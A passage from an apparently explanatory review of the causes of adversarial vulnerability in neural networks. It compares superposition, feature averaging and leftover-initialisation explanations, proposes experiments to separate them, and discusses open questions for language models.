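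Superposition can also explain when attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random initializations arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. They used overlap in the output layer to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than its source and target, and compared these predictions with the actual changes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The high correlation with two dimensions is unsurprising, because so few dimensions tie the class scores closely together. The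 correlation also measures which classes an attack disturbs, not how large the perturbation must be. CIFAR-10 transformers without a narrow layer have more than enough dimensions to keep ten class directions from overlapping, yet Ortega Caro and colleagues' attacks fooled them almost every time. Fragility therefore doesn't require overlap between class directions, though features in earlier layers may overlap.

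Superposition is compatible with the implicit-bias hypothesis and may depend on such a bias. Stevinson and colleagues note that gradient training tends to produce representations that use few dimensions. This forces features to overlap. In transformers without a narrow layer, raising the weight penalty from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A weight penalty could therefore strengthen this source of vulnerability while weakening the one that comes from leftover starting weights.

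Feature averaging and superposition both let many small changes add up. But a network can still recover individual features in superposition, while an averaged unit no longer distinguishes one cluster from another. Averaging occurs even when the network has enough units to represent every cluster separately.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

These differences lead to different predictions for networks trained on clustered data.

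| Test | Feature averaging | Leftover starting weights | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use much smaller starting weights | Still fragile | More robust | No clear prediction |
| Provide more hidden units than features | Still fragile | Still fragile | More robust |
| Attack a network with a different random start | Transfers | Rarely transfers | Transfers if the data fix how features overlap |

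In Vardi and colleagues' experiments on random points, making the networks wider hardly affected their vulnerability, which counts against superposition in that setting. The same test is difficult on photographs because nobody knows how many features they contain.

A network can also be vulnerable for several reasons at once. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so removing one cause may leave robust accuracy unchanged if another remains. Experimenters should therefore measure each weakness separately, as Melamed and colleagues did by restricting attacks to particular directions.

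### Language models

The theorems and experiments above cover synthetic data and images, so they don't show whether the implicit-bias link holds for language models. Some of the rival explanations suggest parallels in text. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B represents more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in 4,096 dimensions, so its output directions must overlap. Salvatore and colleagues expect that, for any given next token, exponentially many meaningless sequences would make a model predict it, but they leave measuring this to future work. Neither argument shows whether gradient descent favours a fragile language model over a robust one.

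The margin theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary language-model training. It requires the network to classify every training example correctly, which is impossible when the same opening words have different continuations in the training text. The attacks also need a new definition, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. An experimenter would have to choose between replacing tokens and perturbing the numerical vectors that represent them, and the implicit-bias hypothesis might hold for one kind of attack but not the other.
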